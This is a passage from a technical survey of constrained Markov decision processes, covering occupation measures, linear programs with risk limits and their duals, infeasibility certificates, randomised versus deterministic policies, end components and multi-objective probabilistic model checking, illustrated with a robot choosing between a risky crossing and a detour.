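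Feinberg and Rothblum had earlier asserted that the set of occupation measures is compact for every absorbing MDP with a compact set of actions and suitably continuous transition probabilities. Piunovskiy and Zhang found a counterexample and traced the error to the step that maps a policy's distribution over paths to its occupation measure. They proved that this map is continuous exactly when the MDP is uniformly absorbing, which is enough for compactness, but left open whether compactness implies uniform absorption. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2024), in *A note on weak compactness of occupation measures*, proved that it does. They also weakened the requirement that the absorbing set be isolated from the other states. Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *Further remarks on absorbing Markov decision processes*, showed that two common definitions of convergence for occupation measures agree on sequences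 whose limit is also an occupation measure, if the transition probabilities satisfy the stronger of the usual continuity conditions in the action. None of these difficulties arises in a finite transient MDP, where the set of occupation measures is always compact.

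## Safety limits as linear programs, 1984 to 1999

Value iteration and policy iteration choose the best action in each state separately. They cannot directly enforce a limit on a policy's total risk across the states it visits, because the risk an agent can take in one state depends on how much it takes in the others. The standard method for such problems is linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. For an MDP, the unknowns are the entries x(s, a) of the occupation measure, the expected number of times the agent uses action a in state s before absorption.

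Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the use of linear programming for MDPs to 1960, when D'Epenoux applied it to discounted MDPs, and De Ghellinck and Manne applied it to long-run averages. Derman's 1970 textbook included a chapter on additional constraints. The book inspired Arie Hordijk and his first doctoral student in Leiden, Lodewijk Kallenberg, to take up the subject. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, proved the main results for undiscounted totals. Hordijk and Kallenberg (1984) then presented linear programming for transient policies with additional constraints in a journal article, *Transient policies in discrete dynamic programming*.

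### The flow equations

A run visits a state either because it starts there or because it arrives from another visit. Each use of action a′ in state s′ leads to s with probability p(s | s′, a′), so the expected visits to a non-absorbing state s satisfy

Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + Σ p(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′),

where the last sum covers all non-absorbing states s′ and their actions a′. There is one such flow equation for each non-absorbing state. The equations hold for every policy, even one with memory, because the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

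The quantities that matter to a designer are linear in x. Let c(s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s directly to the unsafe set, and g(s, a) the probability that it leads directly to the goal. Then

- risk = Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a);
- goal probability = Σ g(s, a) · x(s, a);
- expected time = Σ x(s, a).

The first two formulas hold for the same reason as B = NR.

For the robot, let y be the expected number of times it crosses from Start and d the expected number of times it tries the detour. Every crossing leads to one visit to the ramp, so the expected visits to Ramp are also y. The flow equation for Start is

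y + d = 1 + 0.8d + 0.2y,

which gives d = 5 − 4y. Since d cannot be negative, y lies between 0 ("always detour") and 1.25 ("always cross"). Substituting into the three formulas gives

- risk = 0.01d + 0.1y = 0.05 + 0.06y;
- goal probability = 0.19d + 0.7y = 0.95 − 0.06y;
- expected time = y + d + y = 5 − 2y.

Each additional expected crossing replaces four attempts at the detour. It saves two steps and adds 0.06 to the risk.

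### Why stationary policies suffice

Every policy has an occupation measure that solves the flow equations. In a finite transient MDP the converse also holds: every non-negative solution is the occupation measure of some stationary policy. Given a solution x, let σ be the stationary policy that chooses actions in the proportions

σ(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b),

and chooses any action in states where x is zero. Let Q be the matrix of σ's transition probabilities between non-absorbing states, and let w be the row of total visits, w(s) = Σₐ x(s, a). The flow equations become w = α + wQ. Because σ is transient, I − Q has an inverse, and therefore w = α(I − Q)⁻¹ = αN. This is the row of expected visits under σ. The policy σ thus visits each state w(s) times on average and uses the actions there in the right proportions, so its occupation measure is x.

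A designer can therefore consider only stationary policies, provided that every quantity of interest is linear in x. For any policy with memory, some stationary policy with randomised choices achieves the same risk, goal probability and expected time.

Kallenberg's monograph proves the correspondence under weaker assumptions. Some policies may run forever, but the proof considers only transient policies and requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. An example in the monograph shows what can go wrong without this last requirement. Two states form a loop that the run can never reach from its starting state. The flow equations still permit any number of visits around the loop, since arrivals and departures balance, and these imaginary visits can satisfy a constraint that no actual run satisfies. A transient MDP has no such loop, so the robot can always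 begin at Start without causing this problem.

The same idea gives another test for transience. The test assigns every state a positive starting probability, replaces "=" with "≤" in the flow equations, and maximises the total number of visits. Kallenberg proves that the maximum is finite exactly when every policy is transient. If it is finite, solving the dual program, a companion problem with one variable per state, gives the function m that bounds the expected time to absorption. For the robot, this is again m(Start) = 5 and m(Ramp) = 2.

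In infinite models, a transient policy can have no stationary equivalent. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) gives examples with a fixed initial state. Stationary policies can also be insufficient in finite MDPs that are not transient, but *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) gives technical conditions under which they suffice without transience.

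### The fastest policy within a risk limit

To find the fastest policy whose risk is at most ρ, one solves the linear program

minimise Σ x(s, a)

subject to the flow equations, Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ ρ, and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

An MDP with 50 non-absorbing states and two actions in each gives 100 unknowns, 50 equations and one inequality for the risk limit. Each further limit, such as one on energy use or on the probability of another kind of failure, adds one inequality.

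Suppose the robot has a risk limit of 0.08. Then 0.05 + 0.06y ≤ 0.08, so y can be at most 0.5. The expected time, 5 − 2y, is smallest at y = 0.5, where it is four steps. On average, the robot then attempts the detour d = 3 times and visits Start 3.5 times, so the optimal stationary policy crosses with probability 0.5/3.5 = 1/7 at each visit. This policy takes one fewer step on average than "always detour" and reaches the goal with probability 0.92.

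A lottery policy, which picks a stationary policy at random and then follows it, can produce the same averages. If the robot draws once before it sets out, with probability 0.4 of choosing to always cross and 0.6 of choosing to always take the detour, the expected number of crossings is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. The occupation measure is therefore the same, as are the risk of 0.08 and the expected time of four steps.

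The risk is spread differently, however. After the draw, four robots in ten have a risk of 0.125, which is above the limit, and the others have 0.05. Under the stationary policy every robot starts with a risk of 0.08, but one that has just reached the ramp has a risk of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.116. In both cases the limit applies to the average risk over all runs, calculated at the start. No policy could keep the remaining risk below 0.08 in every state, because the risk from the ramp is at least 0.11.

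For the same reason, the optimal policy depends on where runs begin. Without a risk limit, one policy is optimal from every starting state. Kallenberg gives an example where this fails under a constraint, and it also fails for the robot. If one run in ten begins on the ramp, the flow equations give a risk of 0.056 + 0.06y and an expected time of 4.7 − 2y. With the limit still at 0.08, y falls to 0.4, and the optimal probability of crossing at Start falls from 1/7 to 2/17.

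### When no policy meets the limit

A risk limit of 0.04 would require 0.05 + 0.06y ≤ 0.04, and therefore a negative number of crossings. No x would satisfy all the constraints, so the linear program would be infeasible. Because every policy has an occupation measure, no policy could meet the limit, even if it were randomised or had memory. The designer would have to relax the limit or change the robot or its surroundings.

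A user may not want to rely on the solver for such a conclusion, since software can have bugs. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, propose certificates that anyone can check independently. To show that every policy has a risk above 0.04, it is enough to find a number z(s) for each non-absorbing state such that z(Start) is greater than 0.04 and

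z(s) ≤ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · z(s′)

for every state and action, where the sum covers the non-absorbing states. As with the solution of the optimality equation, applying the inequality repeatedly shows that z(s) is a lower bound on the risk from s under any policy.

The numbers need not be exact. For the robot, z(Start) = 0.045 and z(Ramp) = 0.1 are sufficient:

- cross: 0.045 ≤ 0.1;
- detour: 0.045 ≤ 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.045 = 0.046;
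- ramp: 0.1 ≤ 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.045 = 0.109.

Three comparisons thus prove that no policy meets the limit of 0.04. Every infeasible limit has such a certificate, because the smallest possible risks satisfy the inequalities. An occupation measure that meets a limit, such as y = 0.5 and d = 3 for the limit of 0.08, certifies that the limit is feasible. Funke and colleagues derive these certificates from Farkas' lemma, by which exactly one of two related systems of linear inequalities has a solution. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adapts the method so that one certificate covers the probabilities from all states.

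The certificates depend on transience. If the robot could wait at Start, waiting would add the inequality z(Start) ≤ z(Start), which is always true. The numbers above would still pass every check, even though a robot that waits forever has no risk. Funke and colleagues therefore assume that every policy reaches an absorbing state with probability one.

### The price of risk

When the limit is feasible, the dual of the linear program shows how much time it costs. The dual has a variable v(s) for each non-absorbing state and a price λ ≥ 0 for the risk limit:

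maximise Σ α(s) · v(s) − λρ

subject to v(s) ≤ 1 + λ · c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) for every state and action.

For a fixed λ, the largest v that satisfies these inequalities solves the optimality equation of an ordinary MDP in which each step adds 1 to the total and failure adds λ. The dual objective is then the smallest expected total minus λρ. This is a lower bound on the expected time of any policy that meets the limit, because failure adds at most λρ to that policy's expected total. The best bound comes from the λ that maximizes the objective, and it equals the optimal value of the original program whenever that program has an optimal solution.

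"Always cross" has an expected charge of 2.5 + 0.125λ, and "always detour" has one of 5 + 0.05λ. With ρ = 0.08 the dual gives:

| Price λ | Always cross | Always detour | Smaller charge minus 0.08λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 33.3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 4 |
| 50 | 8.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The best bound, four steps, comes from λ = 2.5/0.075, or about 33.3, where the two charges are equal. This λ is the rate at which the expected time falls as the risk limit rises, so raising the limit from 0.08 to 0.09 saves 33.3 × 0.01, or a third of a step. The rate is the same for all limits between 0.05 and 0.125. Above 0.125 it is zero, because even "always cross" meets the limit. In a larger MDP, the least expected time is a convex, piecewise linear function of the limit, and the rate falls in stages as the limit is relaxed. Kallenberg counts this kind of sensitivity analysis among the practical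 advantages of linear programming.

If the limit is replaced with a fixed penalty for failure, no value of the penalty singles out the policy that crosses with probability 1/7. When the penalty is below 33.3, the optimal policy always crosses, with a risk of 0.125, and when it is above 33.3, the optimal policy always takes the detour, which needs five steps instead of four. At exactly 33.3, every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit. A single combined objective always has an optimal deterministic policy, so randomising helps only when there is a limited amount of risk to share out. A designer can still use penalties to find the value at which the two policies tie, and then mix them in the proportion that meets the limit.

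A dual variable can also show that two limits conflict. For every policy of the robot, the expected time plus 33.3 times the risk equals 6.67. A risk limit of 0.08 and a time limit of 3.5 steps are each feasible alone, but a policy that met both would have a total of at most 2.67 + 3.5 = 6.17, so no such policy exists. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly uses Farkas' lemma to certify that no policy meets the bounds on several reachability probabilities at once.

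A dual solution found for one starting distribution also gives a valid bound for others, because the starting distribution appears only in the dual's objective and not in its constraints. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out the dual for discounted problems in which the agent maximises a reward. That dual is a minimisation, but it has the same property. For the robot that begins on the ramp in one run out of ten, the old values v(Start) = 6.67 and v(Ramp) = 5.67 give a bound of 0.9 × 6.67 + 0.1 × 5.67 − 2.67 = 3.9 steps. In this case the bound is exact, although the optimal policy has changed.

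Altman extended the theory to MDPs with countably many states. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1996) describes the occupation measures that different classes of policies can achieve, and gives conditions under which stationary policies and lotteries over deterministic policies are optimal. With infinitely many states, the linear program has infinitely many variables, and its dual may give a bound strictly below the true optimum. In a sequel with the same main title, Altman (1998) proved that this gap does not exist for transient MDPs under suitable conditions. The sequel also shows how to approximate the optimal value with finite models, without the usual assumption that some policy stays strictly within the limits. Altman's 1999 book covers finite and infinite models. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives,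 such as short delays, a low probability of loss and high throughput.

### How much randomness a limit requires

The non-negative solutions of the flow equations form a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Its vertices are the solutions that are not mixtures of other solutions, and Kallenberg shows that they correspond to the deterministic stationary policies. For the robot, the polytope is a line segment with "always detour" at one end and "always cross" at the other. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving from one vertex to a better one. Without a risk limit, each move changes the action in a single state, so the simplex method is a form of policy iteration.

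A risk limit cuts through the polytope and creates new vertices, such as y = 0.5. At a vertex, the number of positive entries of x is at most the number of equations and limits that involve them. A policy that visits n states under k limits therefore has at most n + k positive entries. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, so some optimal stationary policy uses at most k extra actions in total. With 50 states and one risk limit, that policy chooses at random in at most one state.

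A similar rule holds for lottery policies. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) shows that, under mild conditions, a problem with J limits has an optimal policy that is a lottery over at most J + 1 deterministic stationary policies. Feinberg and Rothblum had already proved this for uniformly absorbing MDPs. Piunovskiy and Zhang also allow policies whose expected time to absorption is infinite, provided that these are not optimal and that costs are non-negative.

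A lottery may also need to reproduce a policy that is not optimal. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in a uniformly absorbing MDP a lottery over at most d + 1 deterministic stationary policies can match any policy on d expected totals. For a finite MDP, this holds because the achievable combinations of d totals form a polytope in d dimensions whose vertices come from deterministic policies, and every point in the polytope is a mixture of at most d + 1 vertices. Their proof covers general state spaces without the continuity conditions that earlier results required. Matching a policy on both risk and time may take three deterministic policies, while minimising time under a risk limit takes two, because an optimal point lies on the boundary of the polytope.

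Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau also state that the smallest number of deterministic policies needed is one more than the dimension of the smallest face of the polytope containing a suitable occupation measure. This formula gives a correct upper bound, but fewer policies can be enough. Suppose a run begins in one of two states with equal probability, and in each state the agent chooses between a left and a right exit. The polytope is then a square. To use each exit half the time in each state, the agent can toss a coin to choose between always going left and always going right, which mixes two deterministic policies. The formula gives three, because the resulting occupation measure is the centre of the square, and the smallest face containing it is the whole square, which has dimension two.

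Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved that deterministic policies suffice in uniformly absorbing MDPs that are atomless, meaning that no individual state has positive probability. The exact state in these models varies so finely that a deterministic rule can use it in place of a random draw, which is not possible in a finite MDP.

### Why deterministic policies are harder to find

Some designers do not want an agent to act at random. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and easier to implement. The only deterministic stationary policy that meets the robot's risk limit of 0.08 is "always detour", which takes five steps.

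A deterministic policy that depends on time can do better. Suppose the robot crosses if it is at Start for its fifth or seventh step, and takes the detour if it is there at any other step. The expected number of crossings is 0.8⁴ × 1.2, or about 0.49, so the risk is 0.0795 and the expected time is 4.02 steps. The delay before crossing replaces the coin toss, because the robot is still at Start by then only with a certain probability.

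Finding the best deterministic policy within a risk limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. For example, suppose a robot has to visit one of 50 sites, each equally likely, and can take a shortcut at each site that saves some time but adds some risk. Choosing the shortcuts that save the most time while keeping total risk within the limit is the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The problem is easy if the policy can randomise. One adds shortcuts in order of time saved per unit of risk until the next one no longer fits, then takes that one with whatever probability uses up the limit. Memory does not help a deterministic policy here, because each site has only one possible history.

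*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) shows that deciding whether a deterministic stationary policy can achieve given values is NP-complete even for two objectives, and encodes the problem as a linear program with some integer variables. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) bases its hardness result on a different problem, finding a path that visits every point of a network exactly once. When each action has only one possible outcome, a deterministic stationary policy that returns to a state repeats the loop forever, so any such policy that reaches the target visits each state at most once.

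With a single risk limit, it is still easy to check whether any deterministic policy meets it, since minimising the risk alone always yields a deterministic policy. Finding the fastest such policy is hard. McMahan shows that problems with a fixed number of steps can be solved approximately. The algorithm reverses the problem and minimises the cost of a policy that must achieve a given value. Each state also records the value that the agent still has to achieve, rounded to limit the number of distinct values. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the permitted error. The method does not extend to several separate limits, for which even approximation is provably hard.

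### Limits on the chance of exceeding a budget

The probability of failure is the sum, over all steps, of the probability of first entering the unsafe set at that step, so a limit on it can be written in terms of the occupation measure. A limit on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a budget generally cannot, because that probability depends on the sum of costs within each run, and the occupation measure records only averages over all runs.

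The two optimal policies for the robot show the difference. They have the same occupation measure, but not the same chance of missing a deadline:

| Policy | Expected steps | Standard deviation | Unfinished after 2 steps | Unfinished after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross with probability 1/7 at each visit | 4 | 3.1 | 0.60 | 0.046 |
| Draw once: always cross (0.4) or always detour (0.6) | 4 | 3.7 | 0.46 | 0.065 |

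The lottery is better with a deadline of two steps, and the stationary policy is better with a deadline of ten. No function of the occupation measure, linear or not, can distinguish them. If the deadline matters, stationary policies are no longer sufficient, because the proof guarantees only equal expected visits.

*The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies problems of this kind, such as whether some policy can finish a project within its budget with a probability of at least 0.85. If costs are whole numbers, one can add the amount spent so far to the state and treat overspending as an unsafe state. The probability of exceeding the budget then becomes an ordinary risk, and the linear program applies to the enlarged MDP. For a deadline of ten steps, the robot needs at most ten copies of each of its two non-absorbing states, but a budget of a million euros, counted in single euros, could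 require a million copies of every state. McMahan notes that finding even one policy that meets a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget is NP-hard, and that the optimisation problem provably cannot be approximated efficiently in general.

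## Which states can reach the goal or stay safe, 1985 to 2007

If the robot has the action "wait" at Start, the equation for the least risk no longer has a single solution, and certificates no longer prove a limit infeasible. The robot can now avoid all risk, but only by waiting forever, which makes its goal probability zero. Under any other policy, it at some point crosses or tries the detour with positive probability, and either can end in failure. Computer scientists faced the same difficulty when they began to verify randomized programs, which can also run forever. They solved it by first working out which transitions are possible and only then computing probabilities.

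### Programs that toss coins

When several processes share a computer, they take turns in an order that the programmer does not control. *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) models such a system as a "concurrent Markov chain". In some states the next state is random, for example because a process tosses a coin. In the others a scheduler chooses the next state, and its choice may depend on the whole history. This is an MDP in a different notation, with the scheduler as the policy. A designer looks for one good policy, but a program is correct only if it meets its specification with probability one under every scheduler.

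Specifications such as "every request eventually receives a response" are formulas of temporal logic, which describes infinite runs. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986) converts each formula into an automaton, a finite device that reads a run and accepts it exactly when the formula is true. Adding the automaton's state to the program's state gives a larger MDP that tracks everything the formula needs. If the robot has to cross the ramp at least once and then reach the goal, one extra bit that records whether it has crossed is enough. The best policy crosses first, then always takes the detour, and succeeds with probability 0.89. A stationary policy that ignores the bit achieves at most 0.875, by always crossing.

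Vardi's algorithm for the general problem took triply exponential time, and Vardi later found an error in a shortcut that would have reduced this to doubly exponential time. Ten years after Vardi's paper, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis's *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* gave an algorithm that takes time quadratic in the size of the program and doubly exponential in the length of the specification. It also proved that the double exponential is unavoidable in the worst case. This is less of a problem in practice because specifications tend to be short and programs large.

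In *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, Hart, Sharir and Pnueli studied whether processes reach a set of goal states with probability one under every fair schedule. They found that, for finitely many states, the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. This observation made much of the later work possible. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995) checked MDPs against statements with other probability bounds, such as "the probability of failure is at most 0.1 under every policy". De Alfaro's 1997 thesis then developed the theory of end components, which describes what an agent can do if it never finishes.

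### Tests that ignore the probabilities

Say that an action "may lead" to a state if it leads there with positive probability. To find the states that cannot reach the goal under any policy, the dead ends:

1. Mark the goal states.
2. Mark every state that has at least one action that may lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The unmarked states are the dead ends.

To find the surely safe states, from which some policy avoids the unsafe set for certain:

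1. Mark the unsafe states.
2. Mark every state in which each action may lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. The unmarked states are surely safe.

This procedure marks states as the test for transience does, but it starts with only the unsafe states instead of all absorbing states. As in that test, an agent in an unmarked state can stay among the unmarked states forever, so its minimum risk of failure is zero. From a marked state, every action has a positive probability of leading to a state marked earlier. If q is the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP and the marking takes n rounds, the risk from any marked state is therefore at least qⁿ under every policy.

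Finding the states from which some policy reaches the goal with probability one takes two nested loops, because an agent must keep a route to the goal open and also never enter a state from which success is no longer certain:

1. Take all states as candidates.
2. Mark the goal states. Then mark every candidate that has an action that leads only to candidates and may lead to a marked state, and continue until nothing changes.
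3. Make the marked states the new candidates, erase the marks and return to step 2. Stop when the set of candidates no longer shrinks.

In each remaining state, an agent can choose the action that led the procedure to mark that state. The agent then stays within the remaining states, and from each of them it has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching the goal within as many steps as there are states. The probability that it misses the goal in k such attempts therefore shrinks geometrically with k, as in an absorbing chain. Conversely, the procedure never discards a state from which some policy reaches the goal with probability one. Such a policy can use only actions that lead to other states of this kind, and these actions must provide a path to the goal.

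For the robot with "wait", the first pass marks Start and Ramp, since both may lead to the goal, and discards the unsafe state. In the second pass, the detour and the only action at Ramp no longer qualify, because they may lead to the discarded state. Neither waiting nor crossing leads to a marked state. Only the goal remains. The three tests give:

| State | Can reach the goal | Can reach it with probability one | Surely safe |
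|---|---|---|---|
| Start, without "wait" | yes | no | no |
| Start, with "wait" | yes | no | yes |
| Ramp | yes | no | no |

In a transient MDP the last two columns always agree, because an agent that never fails must eventually reach the goal. They can differ only in an MDP where the agent can go on forever without failing or reaching the goal.

*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) presents these tests as short programs and recommends running them before any numerical method, because they reduce rounding errors and often save time. The results remain valid when the probabilities are uncertain, provided the designer knows exactly which transitions are impossible. If the detour failed with probability 0.3 or with probability one in a billion, every entry in the table would be the same. If it could not fail at all, Start would be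 surely safe even without "wait", and the robot could reach the goal with probability one. Because the tests cannot distinguish a negligible risk from a large one, they can determine whether a risk limit of zero can be met, but not whether any other limit can.

### End components

An end component consists of a set of states and, for each of them, at least one of its actions, such that

- none of the chosen actions may lead out of the set;
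- by using only the chosen actions, an agent can get from any state in the set to any other.

*Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) gives an equivalent definition of an end component. A set of states in an MDP is an end component if some stationary policy makes it an ergodic group, in Kemeny and Snell's sense, of the resulting Markov chain.

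An MDP can have a huge number of them. If an agent in any of 50 states can move to whichever of the 50 it likes, every non-empty subset is an end component, which makes about 10¹⁵. But two end components that share a state form a larger one together, so the maximal end components, those not contained in any other, never overlap. There are at most as many of them as there are states. To find the ones outside the absorbing states:

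1. Begin with all the non-absorbing states and all their actions.
2. Divide the states into groups within which an agent can get from any state to any other. A standard graph search does this in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.
3. Delete every action that may lead out of its group.
4. Delete every state that has no actions left, and every action that may lead to a deleted state. Repeat this step until nothing changes.
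5. If steps 3 and 4 deleted anything, return to step 2. Otherwise, each remaining group is a maximal end component.

The procedure never deletes any part of an end component, because an end component always lies within a single group and its actions never leave it. What remains satisfies the definition. Each round but the last deletes at least one action, so the number of rounds exceeds the number of actions by at most one. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis had used a similar procedure to search for a set of states in which a scheduler could make a program violate its specification forever.

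At first, Start and Ramp form one group. The detour and the action at Ramp may each lead to the goal or the unsafe state, so step 3 deletes them. Ramp then has no action left, so it is removed along with "cross", which leads there. This leaves only Start with the action "wait", or nothing if the robot cannot wait.

A finite MDP is transient if and only if it has no end component outside its absorbing states. If it has one, an agent that starts there and uses only the component's actions never reaches an absorbing state, so the MDP is not transient. Conversely, if the MDP is not transient, the marking procedure for transience leaves some states unmarked, and each of these has an action that leads only to unmarked states. Keeping one such action in each unmarked state gives a finite Markov chain that never leaves the unmarked states, and every finite chain has at least one ergodic group. That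 group, with the actions kept, is an end component, and it contains no absorbing state because the procedure marks all absorbing states at the start.

De Alfaro proved a stronger statement, which Chatterjee and colleagues use in their analysis of games: under any policy, even one with memory, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. The reason is that when an agent uses an action infinitely often, each state to which the action may lead also occurs infinitely often, with probability one. A run that does not finish must therefore settle in an end component. If the only absorbing states are goal and unsafe states, every policy satisfies

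goal probability + risk + probability of settling in another end component = 1.

The last term is zero in a transient MDP, but once the robot can wait, it can also reduce its risk by giving up.

### Equations with too many solutions

The test for surely safe states removes the ambiguity in the waiting robot's equation for the least risk by showing that Start is surely safe. Setting v(Start) = 0 then gives v(Ramp) = 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.1. The same method works in every finite MDP. An agent can stay in an end component forever, so every state in an end component without unsafe states is surely safe. Once the values of all surely safe states are fixed at zero, the remaining MDP is transient, and its equation has only one solution.

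The largest goal probability is harder to pin down. If g(s) is the largest goal probability from state s, then g(Ramp) = 0.7 + 0.2 · g(Start) and

g(Start) = max{g(Start), g(Ramp), 0.19 + 0.8 · g(Start)}.

The first term comes from waiting and imposes no condition. The second requires g(Start) to be at least 0.875 and the third at least 0.95, so every value from 0.95 to 1 is a solution. Setting the dead ends to zero does not narrow this range this time, because Start is not a dead end.

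The true value is the least non-negative solution of the equation. Value iteration from zero computes the largest probability of reaching the goal within k steps, which rises towards the true value as k grows. Every non-negative solution is at least zero, and applying the equation to both sides preserves the inequality, so no such solution can be smaller than any iterate. Value iteration approaches 0.95 if it starts from zero but stays at 1 if it starts there, and an agent that used the second answer would treat success as certain. Starting from zero avoids this error but does not show how close the current value is to the limit, so safe stopping rules need further work.

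Linear programming can also find the least solution, by minimising the sum of the values while keeping each value at least as large as the one that every action gives. This is attractive for exact answers, but Forejt and colleagues left it out of their comparison of methods because it did not scale to their models, which had 166,016 to about 1.9 million states. Value iteration solved all eight of their test problems, although one took 90,861 rounds.

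Even a correct value can lead to a bad policy. At the solution g(Start) = 0.95, waiting appears to be as good as the detour, because the robot still has a goal probability of 0.95 after waiting. A program that picks any action that attains the maximum might pick "wait" every time, and the robot would never reach the goal. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by recording an action during value iteration only when it strictly improves the value, which waiting never does. From the fifth round on, only the detour improves the value, so the program ends with the right policy.

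Another remedy is to collapse the end components:

- replace all the states of each maximal end component with a single state;
- give this state only those actions of the original states that may lead out of the component;
- redirect every transition into the component to the new state;
- if no action is left, make the new state absorbing.

Within an end component the agent can reach any state it likes with probability one, and from there it can use any exit. All the states in the component therefore have the same largest goal probability, and merging them loses nothing. The collapsed MDP is transient, because any end component in it would expand into one in the original MDP that was larger than a maximal one. In the robot example, the collapse simply deletes "wait". The equation becomes

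g(Start) = max{g(Ramp), 0.19 + 0.8 · g(Start)},

and 0.95 is its only solution. Value iteration now converges to it even if it begins at 1.

The collapse also removes the option of staying in a component forever. This is harmless when an agent wants only to reach the goal, but it would again give 0.05 as the least risk from Start. An extra action in each collapsed state restores the option by leading to a new absorbing state, "stopped", which is neither a success nor a failure. The MDP is still transient and now has three possible endings. Steps within a component no longer count, so the method preserves the probabilities of the endings but not the time a run takes.

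*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this construction to check a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon. Processes in a ring hold tokens, and at each step a scheduler selects one process with a token, which passes it to its left or right neighbour with equal probability. Tokens that meet merge. Under every scheduler, the ring reaches a one-token state with probability one. This is also true if one process is faulty and never passes its token on, so a reachability test cannot detect the fault. The end components do reveal it, because three working processes produce a single end component made up of the three one-token states, in which the token keeps circulating. With a faulty process, the only end component is the state in which that process holds the token. To compare the second and third processes, the paper gives the collapsed component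 a single "stopped" state, labelled with whichever of the two hold the token infinitely often. The label contains both processes if the ring is working, but only the third if the third is faulty.

### Trading one probability for another

A designer may want both a high goal probability and a low risk, but the robot that can wait may have to sacrifice one for the other. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues developed the theory of such tradeoffs in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), first presented at a conference in 2007. Given several temporal properties and a required probability for each, their algorithm decides whether a single policy meets all the requirements, and constructs one if it exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP.

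In their introductory example, an agent has three actions and two targets. The first action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. The second action reaches the second target with probability 0.8 and never reaches the first. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. By randomising, the agent can achieve any mixture of the probability pairs (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). The Pareto curve consists of the achievable pairs in which neither probability can be raised without lowering the other. In this example, it is made up of two line segments, one from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and one from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8).

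The robot's safety is one minus its risk. Waiting forever gives a goal probability of 0 and a safety of 1, "always detour" gives 0.95 for both, and "always cross" gives 0.875 for both. The achievable pairs form a triangle with these three points as corners, and the Pareto curve is the edge from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.95). Along this edge, each additional 0.01 of risk raises the goal probability by 0.19. If the robot cannot wait, the curve shrinks to the point (0.95, 0.95).

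Larger MDPs can have far more complicated curves. Etessami and colleagues start from a known family of road networks in which every road takes some amount of two resources, such as time and money, and convert these amounts into probabilities of reaching one of two targets. The number of corners on the resulting curves grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, so no algorithm can list them all in polynomial time. Approximating a curve takes much less computation. An approximation only needs a set of achievable pairs such that every achievable pair exceeds some member of the set by at most, say, 1% in each probability. One method divides the possible values of the first probability into bands whose ends differ by 1%, and for each band keeps the pair with the highest second probability among those that reach the band. If first probabilities below 0.001 do not matter, about 700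 bands are enough.

Etessami and colleagues use the flow equations to decide whether a policy can meet several requirements. In an MDP that is not transient, the expected number of visits to a state can be infinite, and then the equations have no meaning. They therefore delete every state from which no target is reachable. If a policy would still stay among the remaining states forever, they change it to give it some chance of reaching a target. This change never lowers the probability of reaching any target, and it makes the expected visits finite. They conclude that a stationary policy with randomised choices is always sufficient if all the targets are absorbing and every requirement is a minimum probability of reaching one of them.

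The argument fails for safety because a robot that stops waiting and tries for the goal takes a risk. A stationary policy that waits at Start with probability below one eventually leaves, so its goal probability and risk add up to one. Stationary policies therefore achieve only the two ends of the robot's Pareto curve. The points in between require memory, such as remembering the result of an initial random draw.

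An example from Forejt and colleagues shows how to find a policy with memory. An agent begins in state A, where it can choose "leave", which takes it away for good, or "stay", which keeps it in A or moves it to B with probability 1/2 each. From B it can only return to A. The agent must leave with probability at least 0.6 and stay forever with probability at least 0.3. No stationary policy meets both requirements. If such a policy gives "leave" a positive probability in A, that probability is the same at every visit, so the agent eventually leaves with probability one.

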